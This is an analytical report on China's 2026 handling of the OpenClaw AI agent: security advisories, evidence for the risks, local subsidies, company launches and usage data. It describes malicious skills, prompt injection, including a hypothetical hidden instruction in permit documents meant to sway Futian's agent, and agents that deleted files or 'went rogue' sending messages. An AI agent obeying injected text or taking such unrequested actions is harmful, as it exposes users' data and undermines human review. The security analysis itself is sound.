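On Sunday 22 March, CNCERT and the Cyber Security Association of China gave separate advice to four groups. According to Newsgd's *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, cloud providers, developers*, they advised ordinary users to install OpenClaw on a dedicated device, virtual machine or container rather than an everyday work computer, and to keep private data out of it. They asked companies to have people supervise high-risk actions, and cloud providers to assess and strengthen the machines they rented out, build in security tools and check their software suppliers. Developers received technical recommendations. By then the authorities were asking more of the businesses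 that installed OpenClaw for other people, which made sense because many beginners relied on them.

Unlike the March notices, this public guidance was advisory, and none of it appears to have created a new legal duty or penalty. MIIT's database and the industrial centre used words such as "prohibit", but under headings that called their measures recommendations. Private companies still could not safely ignore the advice, because the Data Security Law already required them to protect the data they handled. The industrial centre also referred factories to existing rules on industrial cybersecurity. A company that leaked customers' data after ignoring advice from four agencies would probably have struggled to defend itself.

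### Were the risks real?

The strongest evidence is for malicious skills. The Wire China reported that in February researchers at Snyk, a Boston cybersecurity company, found critical security issues such as malware in 13 percent of the skills on two platforms, ClawHub and skills.sh. The figure is a share of skills rather than downloads, so it does not show how many users had a dangerous skill. A critical issue can also be a programmer's mistake rather than a deliberate attack.

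Deliberately malicious skills were fairly common, however. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) describes more than 230 that researchers found between 27 January and 1 February. Many were disguised as tools for trading cryptocurrency or managing social media, and their instructions persuaded people to install the malware themselves. MIIT advised users to refuse skills that require them to download a ZIP file, run a script or type in a password. This advice closely matches the method used, and anyone can follow it without reading code.

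The number of exposed installations also supports the warnings, though less precisely. A Chinese college's analysis, *OpenClaw安全性风险全链路分析及提示*, reports that the security firm SecurityScorecard counted more than 135,000 installations in February that strangers could detect on the internet. The university notice on safe use put the figure at over 340,000 worldwide in March. These counts may use different methods, and an exposed installation is not necessarily a hacked one. Without a reliable total for all installations, it is impossible to say whether the exposed share rose or OpenClaw simply had more users.

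OpenClaw's own code had many known flaws. The college counted at least 110 by the end of February, including three for which exploit code had been published. Two weeks later, the industrial centre mentioned more than 80. Such totals depend on what is counted, and they rise when many researchers are looking. Some of those researchers were Chinese. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, reports that CAICT and two universities disclosed a vulnerability and supplied a patch, and that the Beijing AI Safety Institute built a tool to audit OpenClaw's security.

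It is harder to find a well-documented case of someone using prompt injection to steal from an OpenClaw user. PromptArmor's link-preview attack was only a demonstration, and the "lobster victims" who said their agents had given information to strangers did not establish how it happened. But the underlying weakness is beyond doubt, as Willison lists more than a dozen other AI products, from ChatGPT to Slack, in which researchers had found similar leaks.

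That list also suggests that OpenClaw was not uniquely dangerous. Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* argues that the risks are inherent in AI agents, and that OpenClaw's broad permissions and long memory amplify them without adding new kinds. In the first quarter of 2026, CAICT tested agents that run on users' own devices and found that many struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. If the risks are inherent, replacing OpenClaw with a Chinese agent would not remove them, even if it kept the data in China.

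Researchers also kept finding risks to third parties. In May, *OpenClaw or Open Botnet?* (Guofei, 2026), from Texas A&M University, warned that criminals could take over poorly secured agents and combine them into a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one person's control. The owner of a hijacked agent might lose nothing and never notice, so a government has reason to care about these installations even when their owners are happy to take the risk.

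### Attacks, carelessness and model errors

People described many kinds of mishaps as OpenClaw failures, but the causes were very different, as were the precautions that would have helped.

Some of the risks were straightforward attacks. Criminals put fake OpenClaw installers containing password-stealing software on GitHub, and one became the top suggestion in Bing's AI search for "OpenClaw Windows", according to the security company Huntress. MIIT's advice to download OpenClaw from official channels would have helped the victims, but the program's own safety settings didn't, because the attack worked without the real program running.

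Other harm began with a user's mistake. Liao and Chen repeat a developer's story about a friend who was using OpenClaw to write code and had left a browser exposed to the internet through remote-desktop software. Within days, fraudsters had charged the friend's credit card almost to its limit. The story is second-hand, and the remote desktop seems a more likely way in than OpenClaw, but people setting up an agent for the first time will probably make such mistakes.

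The unexpectedly large bills are partly the user's fault and partly the result of how OpenClaw works. Its "heartbeat" contacts the model at intervals even when it has no task, so a user who leaves it running overnight may be charged while reasonably thinking that an idle program costs nothing. The university notice also warned that a single conversation can use over 10,000 tokens.

Suppliers also made mistakes. The OECD's *Chinese AI Security Firm Leaks SSL Private Key in OpenClaw-Based Product* (2026), an AI-written entry in its incident monitor, reports that Qihoo 360, a major Chinese cybersecurity company, left a private encryption key in the installation package of its OpenClaw assistant, 360 Security Claw. Anyone who found the key could have intercepted and altered users' communications. Choosing a product from a well-known security firm is normally sensible, but in this case it would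 have exposed users to an extra risk.

Luo's case involved neither an attacker nor a reckless request, so it was most likely a model error. Another user gave OpenClaw access to iMessage and said it "went rogue" and sent hundreds of unwanted messages. Tiezhen Wang of Hugging Face told The Wire China that a language model works with probabilities and always has a small chance of picking the wrong answer, which an agent then turns into an action. The lethal trifecta does not cover such errors. Cutting QClaw off from the internet after installation would not have helped it understand Luo better, even if the model could still run.

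MIIT's recommendation to confirm each deletion would have given Luo a chance to stop it, as would the later advice to keep OpenClaw off everyday work computers. Luo similarly decided never to let AI touch that computer again. This is a bad result for AI Plus, because a consultant sorting client reports is exactly the kind of office worker Beijing wanted to use agents.

### Could ordinary users follow the advice?

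The warnings reached many people. AI Safety in China reports that posts on the "safe lobster farming manual" passed a million views on Xiaohongshu, a popular Chinese social network, and that WeChat users forwarded a *People's Daily* article on CNCERT's alert more than 100,000 times. But many of these people could not have installed OpenClaw without help. A local newspaper's report of 11 March, *花500元安装的“龙虾”，有人已经花199元卸载了* (2026), says that technicians charging 500 yuan (about $70) for a home installation could not keep up with demand. According to its headline, some customers had already paid 199 yuan to have the program removed.

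People who pay someone to install OpenClaw are unlikely to inspect a skill's code or set up a virtual machine. A dishonest installer can also leave malware behind or copy the customer's keys. Even the simplified instructions were difficult to follow. A checklist from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查*, asks users to run a command and look for a certain address and port number in the output. If it appears, they must edit a configuration file. They should also set a random access token of at least 32 characters, because the program did not require a login by default.

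Some of the simpler advice made OpenClaw much less useful. Keeping private data away from the agent removes the first part of the trifecta, but it also stops the agent from managing an inbox, one of the main reasons people wanted an agent. MIIT told users not to read untrusted documents, yet an agent that answers email or searches the web has to read text from strangers. Updating also carried risks. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agents Cause Data Loss and Operational Disruption Due to Malfunctions* (2026) describes outages after OpenClaw updates, and MIIT had told users to back up their data before each one.

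Cloud providers were better placed to act, since one company can secure thousands of installations at once. A cloud version also keeps the agent away from the files on a user's laptop, but it does not protect anything the user connects to it, such as an email account, and the data is stored on the provider's servers. Engineers at Volcano Engine, the cloud business of TikTok's owner ByteDance, told Caixin that moving OpenClaw to the cloud would not remove the risks without strict isolation and logging. Providers also cannot promise to stop prompt injection. Willison is "deeply suspicious" of products that claim to catch 95 percent of such attacks, because an attacker can keep rewording the instruction until one version gets through.

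No published figures appear to compare harm per user in China before and after the warnings, so there is no good evidence of whether the warnings worked. On 28 May, CSA Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) acknowledged that agents like OpenClaw make people more productive but warned of "serious cybersecurity risks". The danger therefore remained two months after the Chinese warnings, though harm per user could still have fallen. The university notice attributes the exposed installations to older versions of OpenClaw, which accepted connections from any address by default. This suggests that the developers had since made the default safer, an improvement that probably owed little to official advice. A safer default protects even people who never read a manual, as long as they install the update.

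## Why did local governments subsidise OpenClaw at the same time?

On 7 March 2026, the day before Xinhua published its risk warning, Longgang district in Shenzhen proposed to help companies pay for OpenClaw. Longgang is home to the electronics company Huawei, and in 2025 it set up China's first AI and robotics bureau, according to Reuters' *China Tech Hubs Fund Super-Efficient One-Person Companies Using OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). Other districts followed within days. Cheng (2026), in *China's OpenClaw push*, counted six that released draft subsidy packages in a single week. Most of these offers were drafts for public comment, which did not commit the districts to paying anything.

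### What Longgang offered

Longgang's draft has ten clauses, and only the first four name OpenClaw:

- **Installation and code.** Longgang encouraged commercial platforms to open "lobster service zones" that would install OpenClaw free of charge, and promised some of them a subsidy. Developers could get up to 2 million yuan (about $290,000) for contributing key code to major international projects, publishing skills for Longgang's main industries, or connecting OpenClaw to robots and other devices.
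- **Data.** The district would open public data on transport, healthcare, low-altitude flight and city management, with sensitive details removed. It would pay half the cost of data services for OpenClaw projects and 30 percent of the price of a "lobster box", a storage device sold ready to run an agent.
- **Purchases.** Vouchers for "OpenClaw digital employees" would cover up to 40 percent of what a company spent on buying or building an OpenClaw system, to a maximum of 2 million yuan a year.
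- **Demonstrations.** Each year officials would pick outstanding projects in fields including manufacturing, healthcare and "smart government", and refund 30 percent of the cost, up to 1 million yuan.

Under the third clause, a company that spent 3 million yuan on an OpenClaw system could get back 1.2 million. The subsidy is capped at 2 million yuan, which a company reaches by spending 5 million, so one that spent 8 million would get back only a quarter of its costs. The tenth clause, on prizes, ends with a rule that a recipient of two overlapping awards gets only the higher one. If that rule covers only prizes, a company whose 3-million-yuan project also won demonstration status could recover 2.1 million yuan, or 70 percent of its costs.

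These amounts are ceilings. Under Longgang's rules for its existing AI subsidies, a company applies with contracts and invoices for money it has already spent. If claims exceed the year's budget, the district cuts every payment in proportion. If the OpenClaw vouchers worked the same way and claims came to twice the budget, the 1.2 million yuan would fall to 600,000.

Most of the other clauses concern one-person companies, in which the founder uses AI for work that staff would otherwise do. Newcomers would get three months of free computing power, up to two months' free lodging and up to 18 months of discounted office space. The district would also invest up to 10 million yuan in promising early-stage projects, through a fund that takes a share of the company in return. Reuters linked this figure to companies that build notable OpenClaw applications, but the clause does not require a project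 to use OpenClaw. The most that any single clause offered a company specifically for OpenClaw was 2 million yuan a year. Longgang was considering far larger sums for AI in general. A proposed revision of its main AI measures would refund up to half of a company's computing costs, to a maximum of 20 million yuan.

The fifth clause would refund 30 percent of the fees that companies pay to use AI models, up to 1 million yuan a year. Longgang Media Convergence Group's *Longgang helps global AI developers launch at 'zero cost'* (2026), an official summary in English, presented this as help for solo startups. But the Chinese text covers only companies that use AI to generate content, and only leading domestic models. An accountant who ran OpenClaw as an office assistant would therefore get nothing, whichever model it used.

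The only security condition in the ten clauses is that sensitive details be removed from public data. MIIT had warned about OpenClaw's default settings a month earlier.

### How the other offers compared

Local governments made similar offers, including free installation, cheap computing and support for one-person companies, but their largest sums were for different things.

| Place | Date in 2026 | Largest offer reported | Does it name OpenClaw? | Status |
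|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longgang, Shenzhen | 7 March | 10 million yuan of equity investment | Yes | Draft |
| Wuxi High-Tech Zone | 9 March | 5 million yuan for robotics and automated inspection | Yes | Draft |
| Hefei High-Tech Zone | 10 March | 10 million yuan in computing vouchers | Yes | Proposal |
| Longhua, Shenzhen | 10 March | 20 million yuan for public service platforms | No, "AI agents" | Draft |
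| Changshu | March | 6 million yuan for projects in talent programmes | Yes | Proposal |
| Qianhai, Shenzhen | Undated | Free trial of an AI platform for up to three months | Yes | Not marked as a draft |

Wuxi attached the clearest security conditions. Reuters reported that cloud platforms providing OpenClaw would have to block its access to directories of sensitive data. The zone would also explore setting up a compliance centre to advise on matters such as sending data abroad. The first condition resembles MIIT's advice to limit the agent's access, but it would have had more force because a platform that ignored it could presumably lose its subsidy. Wuxi's subsidies were less generous than the headline figure suggests. According to *Wuxi High-Tech Zone launches supportive policies for OpenClaw project* (Cang, 2026), 5 million yuan was for breakthroughs such as intelligent robots, while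 a project that used OpenClaw to develop a specialised industrial model and won national approval would get 500,000 yuan.

Hefei's 10 million yuan was not cash either. According to China Securities Journal, the city offered up to 10 million yuan in vouchers for computing power, 1 million for training data and 2 million for the use of models. A single founder with one agent would be unlikely to have computing bills large enough to use all of that. Jiemian News' *Chinese cities race to attract AI startups amid OpenClaw boom* reported that Hefei also planned to open hospitals, factories and city services for testing agents. This might be worth more than the vouchers to a startup without customers.

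Longhua's draft policy offered the largest sum, 20 million yuan, and had the most general wording. The money was for projects that build shared platforms for the whole agent industry, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Longhua unveils draft policy to accelerate AI agent industry* (2026). Individual companies could get up to 3 million yuan in computing vouchers, or up to 4 million for solving one of 100 practical problems that the district would publish. Longhua also offered up to 5 million yuan to companies whose algorithms appear on the CAC's filing list for synthetic media, which would have rewarded them for going through one of the central government's control procedures.

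Qianhai, a special economic zone in Shenzhen, offered teams in its one-person-company community a platform that combined OpenClaw with access to mainstream AI models. It also promised them access to the international internet for research, which most people in China don't have. The measures are undated, but they must be later than 30 January, when the program took the name OpenClaw, and they may well have followed the March notices.

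Some help came from outside the districts. Caixin's *Chinese Cities Race to Build AI-Agent Hubs Around OpenClaw* (2026) reported that Shanghai ran a developer competition. The state-backed National Supercomputing Internet Platform gave each OpenClaw user 10 million free tokens for two weeks and then charged 0.1 yuan per million, according to *China's OpenClaw boom*. The free tokens were worth only 1 yuan at that price, but a national platform was openly supporting OpenClaw in the same month as the notices.

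### Why districts moved so fast

Longgang already had a policy it could attach OpenClaw to. At the start of its draft, the district promises to carry out Shenzhen's plan for one-person companies, which took effect on 1 January 2026, before OpenClaw had its final name. Shenzhen Daily's *Shenzhen Action Plan for Building a Pioneer AI OPC Entrepreneurship Ecosystem (2026-2027)* (2026) describes a target of more than ten communities by the end of 2027, where such companies get shared premises and services. Officials needed founders to fill these communities and could look for them among the people queuing for OpenClaw.

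Districts also had to compete for those founders. A one-person company has no factory to move and may have no staff, so its owner can choose whichever place offers the best terms. Wuxi offered up to three years of free office space, and up to 120,000 yuan in living subsidies to first-time entrepreneurs in its OpenClaw community. Changshu offered 30 days of free office space, lodging and meals, followed by rent subsidies. Jiemian News judged the local governments' motives "largely economic". The benefits support this, since much of the spending would have helped newcomers settle in the district regardless of what software they used.

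Cheng goes further, arguing that districts were starting to compete over the number of running agents and the computing power they used, rather than over companies and jobs. Longgang's draft only partly supports this, because its vouchers would have covered a share of a company's spending regardless of how much the agent did afterwards. Haizhu, a district of Guangzhou, provided better evidence in June. It offered three tiers of subsidies to companies that develop agents or use models heavily, based on their average daily use of tokens or models over the previous six months, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *单项扶持最高500万元！广州海珠出台人工智能OPC创新发展措施* (2026). Token use is easy to count but is a poor measure of useful work, since an agent that fails at a task ten times uses more tokens than one that succeeds the first time.

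Approval from higher authorities was another incentive. Longgang and Wuxi both presented their drafts as part of AI Plus, which requires tangible results. A different Longgang programme, which has tested new technology in public building projects since 2024, shows some of the rewards for officials. Xinhua reported in October 2026 that the district treats officials' record of innovation as an important consideration when deciding on appointments. Its technology bureau, discipline inspectors and auditors have also listed the matters in which officials can be excused if an experiment fails. On 20 October the National Development and Reform Commission, which coordinates AI Plus, named the programme a national model case.

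This evidence shows that the district can see and count successes such as a new service zone or a demonstration project. Officials would find it much harder to get credit for preventing a data leak. The evidence does not prove that anyone in Longgang subsidised OpenClaw in the hope of promotion.

Employment was another reason. If companies were hiring fewer graduates, some graduates might start their own. By June the central government had taken up this idea. It called for faster development of AI-powered one-person companies in a plan for the platform economy, and in October it included new forms of AI entrepreneurship in its employment policy, as Xinhua's *China's "city of the future" builds hub for AI-powered one-person companies* (2026) reported. A Fudan University team counted 426 communities for such companies in 65 cities by May, so local governments had embraced the policy widely,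 though the count doesn't measure how many of the companies earned their founders a living.

### What became of the offers

Longgang's draft measures gave their start date only as "X month X day" of 2026. The district does not appear to have published a final version by early December, and no final version is known for Wuxi. It is unclear whether Hefei and Longhua adopted theirs. A district can also carry out parts of a draft without adopting all of it, and Longgang did something like this.

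In June it advertised a free seven-day course on starting a one-person company, with 40 places open to people from anywhere in China. Graduates who set up in Longgang could get two months' free lodging, the same period as in the March draft. But students would learn to build agents on ByteDance's platform Coze, according to Luo Shiyi (2026) in *龙岗启动免费OPC创业培训 有意者可登录“技能广东”官网报名*, which does not mention OpenClaw.

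On 4 September, Longgang launched its own agent, Long Aiqi, which explains government policies to local companies and helps them deal with officials. Each company that signed up could get up to 1 billion free tokens from a total of 100 billion, enough for 100 companies to take the maximum. Yan (2026), in *又一龙搭子投入使用，龙岗将AI全面嵌入企业服务体系*, quotes an official at the district's data company who valued 1 billion tokens at about 10,000 yuan. At that price, all the free tokens were worth around 1 million yuan. Later that month, Yan reported that Longgang had about 13,000 companies in the AI and robotics industries.

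No figures are available for money paid under any of the OpenClaw clauses. Longgang does pay some of its subsidies. Yan reports that its robot vouchers, a separate scheme to bring robots into factories, had paid out more than 10 million yuan by September. The lack of OpenClaw payments also doesn't necessarily mean that the district would have withheld the money, because its existing AI scheme refunds spending from the previous year. If the OpenClaw vouchers had worked the same way, the first payments might not have arrived until 2027, even if the district had adopted the draft in the spring.

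Elsewhere, subsidies for one-person companies continued to spread. Guangdong province issued a plan to support them on 16 March, five days after Bloomberg reported the notices, according to *18 measures to boost OPC!* (2026). Haizhu adopted its measures on a trial basis on 24 June. They offer up to 300,000 yuan a year towards the running costs of a "one-person" company, which in Haizhu can have as many as ten people. In July, several Beijing districts published or revised similar policies. The Beijing News' *北京多区竞发“英雄帖” AI“一人公司”迎来黄金时代* (2026) reported that Dongcheng's draft policy would refund half of a company's computing and model costs, up to 1 million yuan. The district allowed only seven days for comments because demand was urgent.

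By November the policy had reached individual neighbourhoods. Daling, a community in Longhua, opened a centre to help founders with registration, taxes and finding orders, and a local association of online exporters presented a plan for running it (Wang and Hong, 2026, *大岭社区OPC服务中心揭牌*).

OpenClaw's name had largely disappeared from these later accounts. Haizhu's measures include a service area where founders can get help installing "agent tools", which closely resembles Longgang's lobster service zones but doesn't use the lobster name. Officials may have found the name awkward after the security warnings, or they may have seen that there were now many alternatives. By mid-March, Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance and others had released similar products. Longhua had already chosen the general term "AI agents" on 10 March, the day before the notices became public, so caution about the notices is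 unlikely to be the whole explanation. General wording is also less likely to go out of date. Longgang meant its measures to run for three years, and OpenClaw had existed for less than four months.

### Did the subsidies contradict the restrictions?

For most of the people affected, the local subsidies did not conflict with Beijing's restrictions, although many reports, such as The Standard's *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijing's security concerns*, presented them as opposed. The March notices covered what state employees could install, and the local offers were mainly for private companies and individual founders. A games developer in Longgang could claim a voucher for OpenClaw even though a clerk at a nearby state bank had to remove it. MIIT wrote its advice on the assumption that companies would keep using the program.

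*China's OpenClaw boom* suggests that the central authorities were tacitly allowing local experiments. That is plausible, since nobody is known to have ordered Longgang to withdraw its draft. But central officials may not yet have agreed on a position, which would have looked much the same from outside.

The two policies did conflict over the state's own use of OpenClaw. Longgang wanted demonstration projects in "smart government", and the notices covered government offices. A project could still have gone ahead where the notices only required approval, but not where they banned OpenClaw. Longgang's purchase vouchers were also open to "enterprises", with no exception for state-owned ones. The district could have offered a state company 40 percent of the cost of a system that the company's superiors had told it not to install.

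Futian, another Shenzhen district, had gone further than offering money. On the weekend of 7 and 8 March it launched AI Digital Employee 2.0, informally known as the "Government Lobster". According to China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026), the system replaced a 2025 assistant that used the Chinese model DeepSeek, and was built around DinTal Claw, a localised version of OpenClaw. When someone applied to change a health permit, it could download and review seven types of document and give staff an opinion within minutes, a check that had previously taken up to a working day. It could also sort and analyse public complaints on a single command, a job that had taken employees up to a month.

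Xiao Yanghua, chief scientist of the company that developed the system, said it ran within the government's "external network" and used its existing cloud security. This term normally refers to a network for unclassified government work that is separate from both the classified network and the public internet. The arrangement is much closer to MIIT's advice than running OpenClaw on an official's laptop would be, and should make it harder for the agent to send private data to a stranger.

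It would not stop every prompt injection. An applicant could still hide an instruction to recommend approval in a document. Futian's main protection was that the agent only advised and staff made the decision. That helps as long as staff keep reading the documents themselves, which becomes less likely as the system saves them more time.

The description of the network comes from a supplier who hoped to sell the system to other governments, and no independent test of it is known. Still, Shenzhen's government republished the China Daily article on its website on 13 March, two days after the Bloomberg report, so the city evidently saw no need to hide the project. Futian may have had approval, or its superiors may have thought the notices did not cover a modified version on a government network. Either would fit the mixed instructions that reporters described.

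Longgang's government also continued to use agents. In May the district introduced one for city management that detects flooding and illegal street stalls and drafts a response. Yan does not connect this agent with OpenClaw.

A more serious conflict concerned private users, whom the notices did not protect. Longgang wanted service zones to install OpenClaw for anyone who asked, just as MIIT and CNCERT were warning that beginners were running it with unsafe settings. It also offered up to 2 million yuan for new skills without requiring anyone to check their code, weeks after researchers had found more than 230 malicious ones. An investor quoted in China Securities Journal under the pseudonym Li Tian expected security to become a precondition for selling agents, and Longgang could have applied the same condition to its subsidies. Wuxi had already put a security condition into a subsidy scheme,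 and Longgang could easily have required every service zone to set an access password and close the control port before handing OpenClaw to a customer.

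## Did the restrictions slow companies and users?

Chinese technology companies kept releasing agents after the March notices, sometimes on the same day as a new official warning. Ordinary Chinese users began losing interest in OpenClaw in April, but interest also fell worldwide, and most of the reasons journalists give have little to do with Beijing.

### Launches and warnings in the same weeks

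MiniMax was one of the first Chinese companies to release its own version. According to ThePrint, it launched MaxClaw, an agent built on OpenClaw, in late February. On a Friday in early March, engineers from Tencent's cloud unit installed OpenClaw for students, retirees and office workers outside the company's headquarters in Shenzhen. Nearly 1,000 people queued, as Gordon (2026), in *‘Raise a lobster’*, reported for Fortune. Other dates come from CFR's *China’s platform economy is an AI deployment engine*, by the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, and from the Chinese technology site DoNews. The launches and the warnings overlapped:

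| Date in 2026 | Warnings and restrictions | Launches and promotion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | MIIT's database warns about OpenClaw's settings | |
| Late February | | MiniMax launches MaxClaw |
| Early March | | Tencent holds its installation day in Shenzhen |
| 10 March | CNCERT calls the default settings "extremely fragile" | |
| 11 March | Bloomberg reports the March notices; MIIT's database publishes its dos and don'ts | People queue at Baidu's Beijing headquarters to have OpenClaw installed |
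| 12 March | An MIIT institute warns factories | SenseTime connects its assistant, Office Raccoon, to OpenClaw |
| 17 March | The Ministry of State Security releases its "lobster" manual | Baidu holds an OpenClaw event in Beijing |
| 22 March | CNCERT publishes guidance for four groups | Baidu launches DuMate |
| 2 April | | Tencent Cloud launches ClawPro |
| 20 May | | Alibaba launches MuleRun |

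Several products came out during the same weeks, though their exact release dates are unclear. Tencent released QClaw for individuals and WorkBuddy for offices in March. ByteDance's ArkClaw and Alibaba's CoPaw appeared at about the same time, according to *腾讯QClaw将停运，轰轰烈烈的全民养虾运动画上句号* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. The model company Zhipu launched AutoClaw. *China is Devouring OpenClaw Raw*, by weijinresearch, lists MiClaw, a test version from the phone maker Xiaomi, among the new products.

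SenseTime's launch is weak evidence that companies felt free to ignore the notices, because the product must have been ready before Bloomberg's story. Baidu's DuMate and Tencent's ClawPro are better evidence, because Baidu had eleven days to reconsider and Tencent had three weeks, and both had already seen warnings from several agencies.

The warnings may have influenced what the companies built. Baidu sold businesses a version of DuMate with a secure sandbox, permission controls and a step for authorising actions. ClawPro offered companies four layers of security and three levels of control over token spending. These features resemble the official advice on isolation, limited access and human approval. Corporate customers would probably have demanded most of them anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the warnings influenced them.

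### Why companies wanted agents

Model companies and cloud providers sell tokens, and agents use far more of them than chatbots do. China Briefing's *China Agentic AI OpenClaw Boom* (2026) notes that a single task takes several calls to the model. Each call includes the instructions and the conversation so far. If the text is 10,000 tokens long at the first call and grows by 1,000 with each later call, the model reads 145,000 tokens over ten calls, more than fourteen times as many as for a single 10,000-token question.

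Published estimates are of a similar size. CFR estimates that an agent uses 5 to 30 times as many tokens for a task as a chatbot uses for a conversation. Tech Buzz China, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that OpenClaw agents need 10 to 50 times the computing power of a normal chat session, partly because they check in every 30 minutes. The first estimate counts tokens and the second computing power, and a short task may use little more of either than a long chat. Still, a company that persuaded its chatbot users to try an agent could expect to sell them many times more tokens.

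Smaller model companies such as MiniMax, Zhipu and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, had to compete for chatbot users with companies that already owned China's most popular apps. ETO's *OpenClaw takes China by storm* (2026), a digest of Chinese technology news, describes OpenClaw as a source of token demand that let the smaller companies avoid the high cost of attracting consumers. An agent's owner buys tokens every day without necessarily opening the model company's app.

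Tencent had more to gain from bringing agents into its existing apps. Its chatbot Yuanbao had 109 million users, compared with 315 million for ByteDance's Doubao, according to figures Gordon takes from The Information. But Tencent owned WeChat, and an agent is more useful when it can reach the user's messages and payments. CFR notes that Tencent and Alibaba can offer messaging, payment, social media and shopping services within their own groups, whereas an American user has to connect an agent to apps from several companies. A person who runs an agent through WeChat, rents a Tencent server for it and stores its files in Tencent Docs also has more reason to stay with Tencent.

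The companies' versions differ from the original OpenClaw in three main respects:

- **Hosting.** QClaw runs on the user's own computer, like the original, but installs with one click and takes orders through WeChat. Several rivals, including Moonshot's KimiClaw, offer cloud hosting or easier installation, so users do not need to keep a computer running or type commands.
- **Permissions.** DuMate runs on a company's own machines but confines the agent to a sandbox, which the original leaves off by default. QClaw kept files on the user's computer, which helped privacy but did not prevent it from deleting Luo's documents.
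- **Models.** The original works with models from many suppliers. Chinese companies often combine the agent with their own model, and weijinresearch describes the sale of tokens together with installation as the business model. This spares beginners the trouble of obtaining an access key, but it also keeps their token spending with one company.

### How investors reacted

Shares linked to OpenClaw fell on 11 March after Bloomberg reported the notices. Tencent lost much of its gain from earlier that day, while MiniMax lost all of its gain and traded more than 1 percent lower. ThePrint says the craze had helped drive MiniMax's shares up nearly 640 percent since the company listed two months earlier, and that MiniMax was worth about $49 billion, more than Baidu.

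By 14 March Tencent's shares had still gained 8.9 percent over the week, and MiniMax's had gained 27.4 percent since the previous weekend, according to Gordon. Investors evidently did not expect the notices to do lasting damage. They may have had other reasons to buy, including a report on 10 March that Tencent was building a new agent for WeChat.

MiniMax also depended little on the Chinese state sector. It earned more than 70 percent of its 2025 revenue abroad, where the March notices did not apply. Its total revenue that year was only $79 million, against a net loss of $1.8 billion, and investors valued the company at roughly 620 times annual revenue. At that price, the shares reflected hopes about the distant future and were a poor measure of how many people were using agents in March.

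### How many people used OpenClaw?

SecurityScorecard counted 85,000 active OpenClaw installations in China in mid-March and 48,900 in the United States. CFR cites these figures as evidence of China's lead in adoption. The US has about a quarter of China's population, so by this count OpenClaw was more common per person there.

The count also misses most kinds of use. SecurityScorecard scans the internet for installations that outsiders can detect, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* describes as exposed. The scan will usually miss a copy on a laptop behind a home router. 凤凰网 reports that QClaw gained several million users within a week of its test release, dozens of times the number of installations that SecurityScorecard found in China. That difference is too big to ignore, although the article gives no source for its number and many of those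 people probably tried QClaw only once.

Cloud providers can also distort comparisons between countries. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that SecurityScorecard found installations heavily concentrated at large cloud and hosting companies. Chinese platforms offered one-click installation of OpenClaw, so if they left it visible from the internet, China's total would rise faster than its number of users. On 31 January, the security company Censys counted more than 21,000 installations, with more in the US than in China. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* attributes the distribution to where cloud providers operate, where people adopted the program and how they set it up.

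Capelouto (2026) reports in *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China*, for the news site Semafor, that the US had overtaken China in the number of installations by September, but does not give the counts. This is the latest available comparison, and it suggests that use in China fell, or at least grew more slowly than in the US. It could also mean that Chinese users followed official advice from CNCERT to keep OpenClaw's control port off the internet. According to longform.social, closing the port removes an installation from the headline count even if the program keeps running, so the warnings could have reduced the count without stopping anyone from using OpenClaw.

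Other figures show a decline that is too large for closed ports to explain. 虎嗅网's *OpenClaw 2.0发布难阻用户流失，龙虾之父困于浪潮* (2026), on a Chinese business site, gives these worldwide numbers:

| Measure | At or near the peak | Late August |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to OpenClaw's GitHub page | About 28.8 million in April | Under 10 million |
| New GitHub stars | 5,900 a day in February and March | About 800 a week |
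| Weekly downloads from npm, a library of software packages | Over 1.5 million in mid-March | Back to the level before the craze |

The number of new stars fell by about 98 percent. New stars measure new interest, since someone who starred the project in February cannot star it again. Downloads are closer to actual use, but they also rise whenever existing users install an update. OpenClaw's developers released 106 stable versions in 230 days, then none for nearly seven weeks before version 2.0 came out on 31 August. Part of the fall in downloads therefore reflects this pause in updates.

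### What the token figures show

While OpenClaw declined, total AI use in China grew very quickly. The government's National Data Administration put it at 100 trillion tokens a day at the end of 2025 and 140 trillion in March 2026, The Wire China reported. By June it had passed 500 trillion, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). In an October speech covered by EconoTimes' *Tencent Executive Links China’s 500 Trillion Daily Token Calls to AI Growth*, Tencent executive Tang Daosheng gave the same figure for July and cited WorkBuddy as an example of AI at work.

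China's total token use shows no sign that OpenClaw sped up its growth. Daily use rose 40 percent between December and March, but it had previously grown faster. TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026) puts daily use in early 2024 at only about 100 billion tokens. It then grew a thousandfold in roughly two years, doubling about every ten weeks on average. At that rate, it would have more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026. A slowdown isn't surprising, because growth from a tiny base is bound to be fast at first.

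Usage then more than tripled between March and June, while interest in OpenClaw collapsed. The two figures may not be fully comparable, since TechNode attributes the June figure to Chinese media reports rather than the data agency. Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026), published in Korean in August, still put average daily usage at more than 140 trillion tokens. If the June figure is even roughly right, neither the March notices nor the end of the craze stopped AI use from growing.

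It is less clear how much of this growth came from agents, because the totals combine all use of models by people and companies, and nobody has published a separate count for agents. Zhou Zhifeng, a partner at the investment firm Qiming, told Xinhua that programming and agents now used tokens on a different scale from chat, which makes agents a likely cause of the growth. Token use can therefore rise sharply while the number of users barely changes, because one programmer running an agent all day can use more tokens than many people asking a chatbot questions.

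Token sales also gave Chinese companies a market that Beijing's restrictions did not reach. By 26 July, Chinese models had led American ones for 13 weeks in a row in weekly usage figures from OpenRouter, a service through which programmers around the world buy access to models. Many developers choose Chinese models because they are cheap. They can cost between a fifth and a twentieth as much as American models, according to OpenRouter estimates cited by CFR.

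### Bills, disappointment and paid removal

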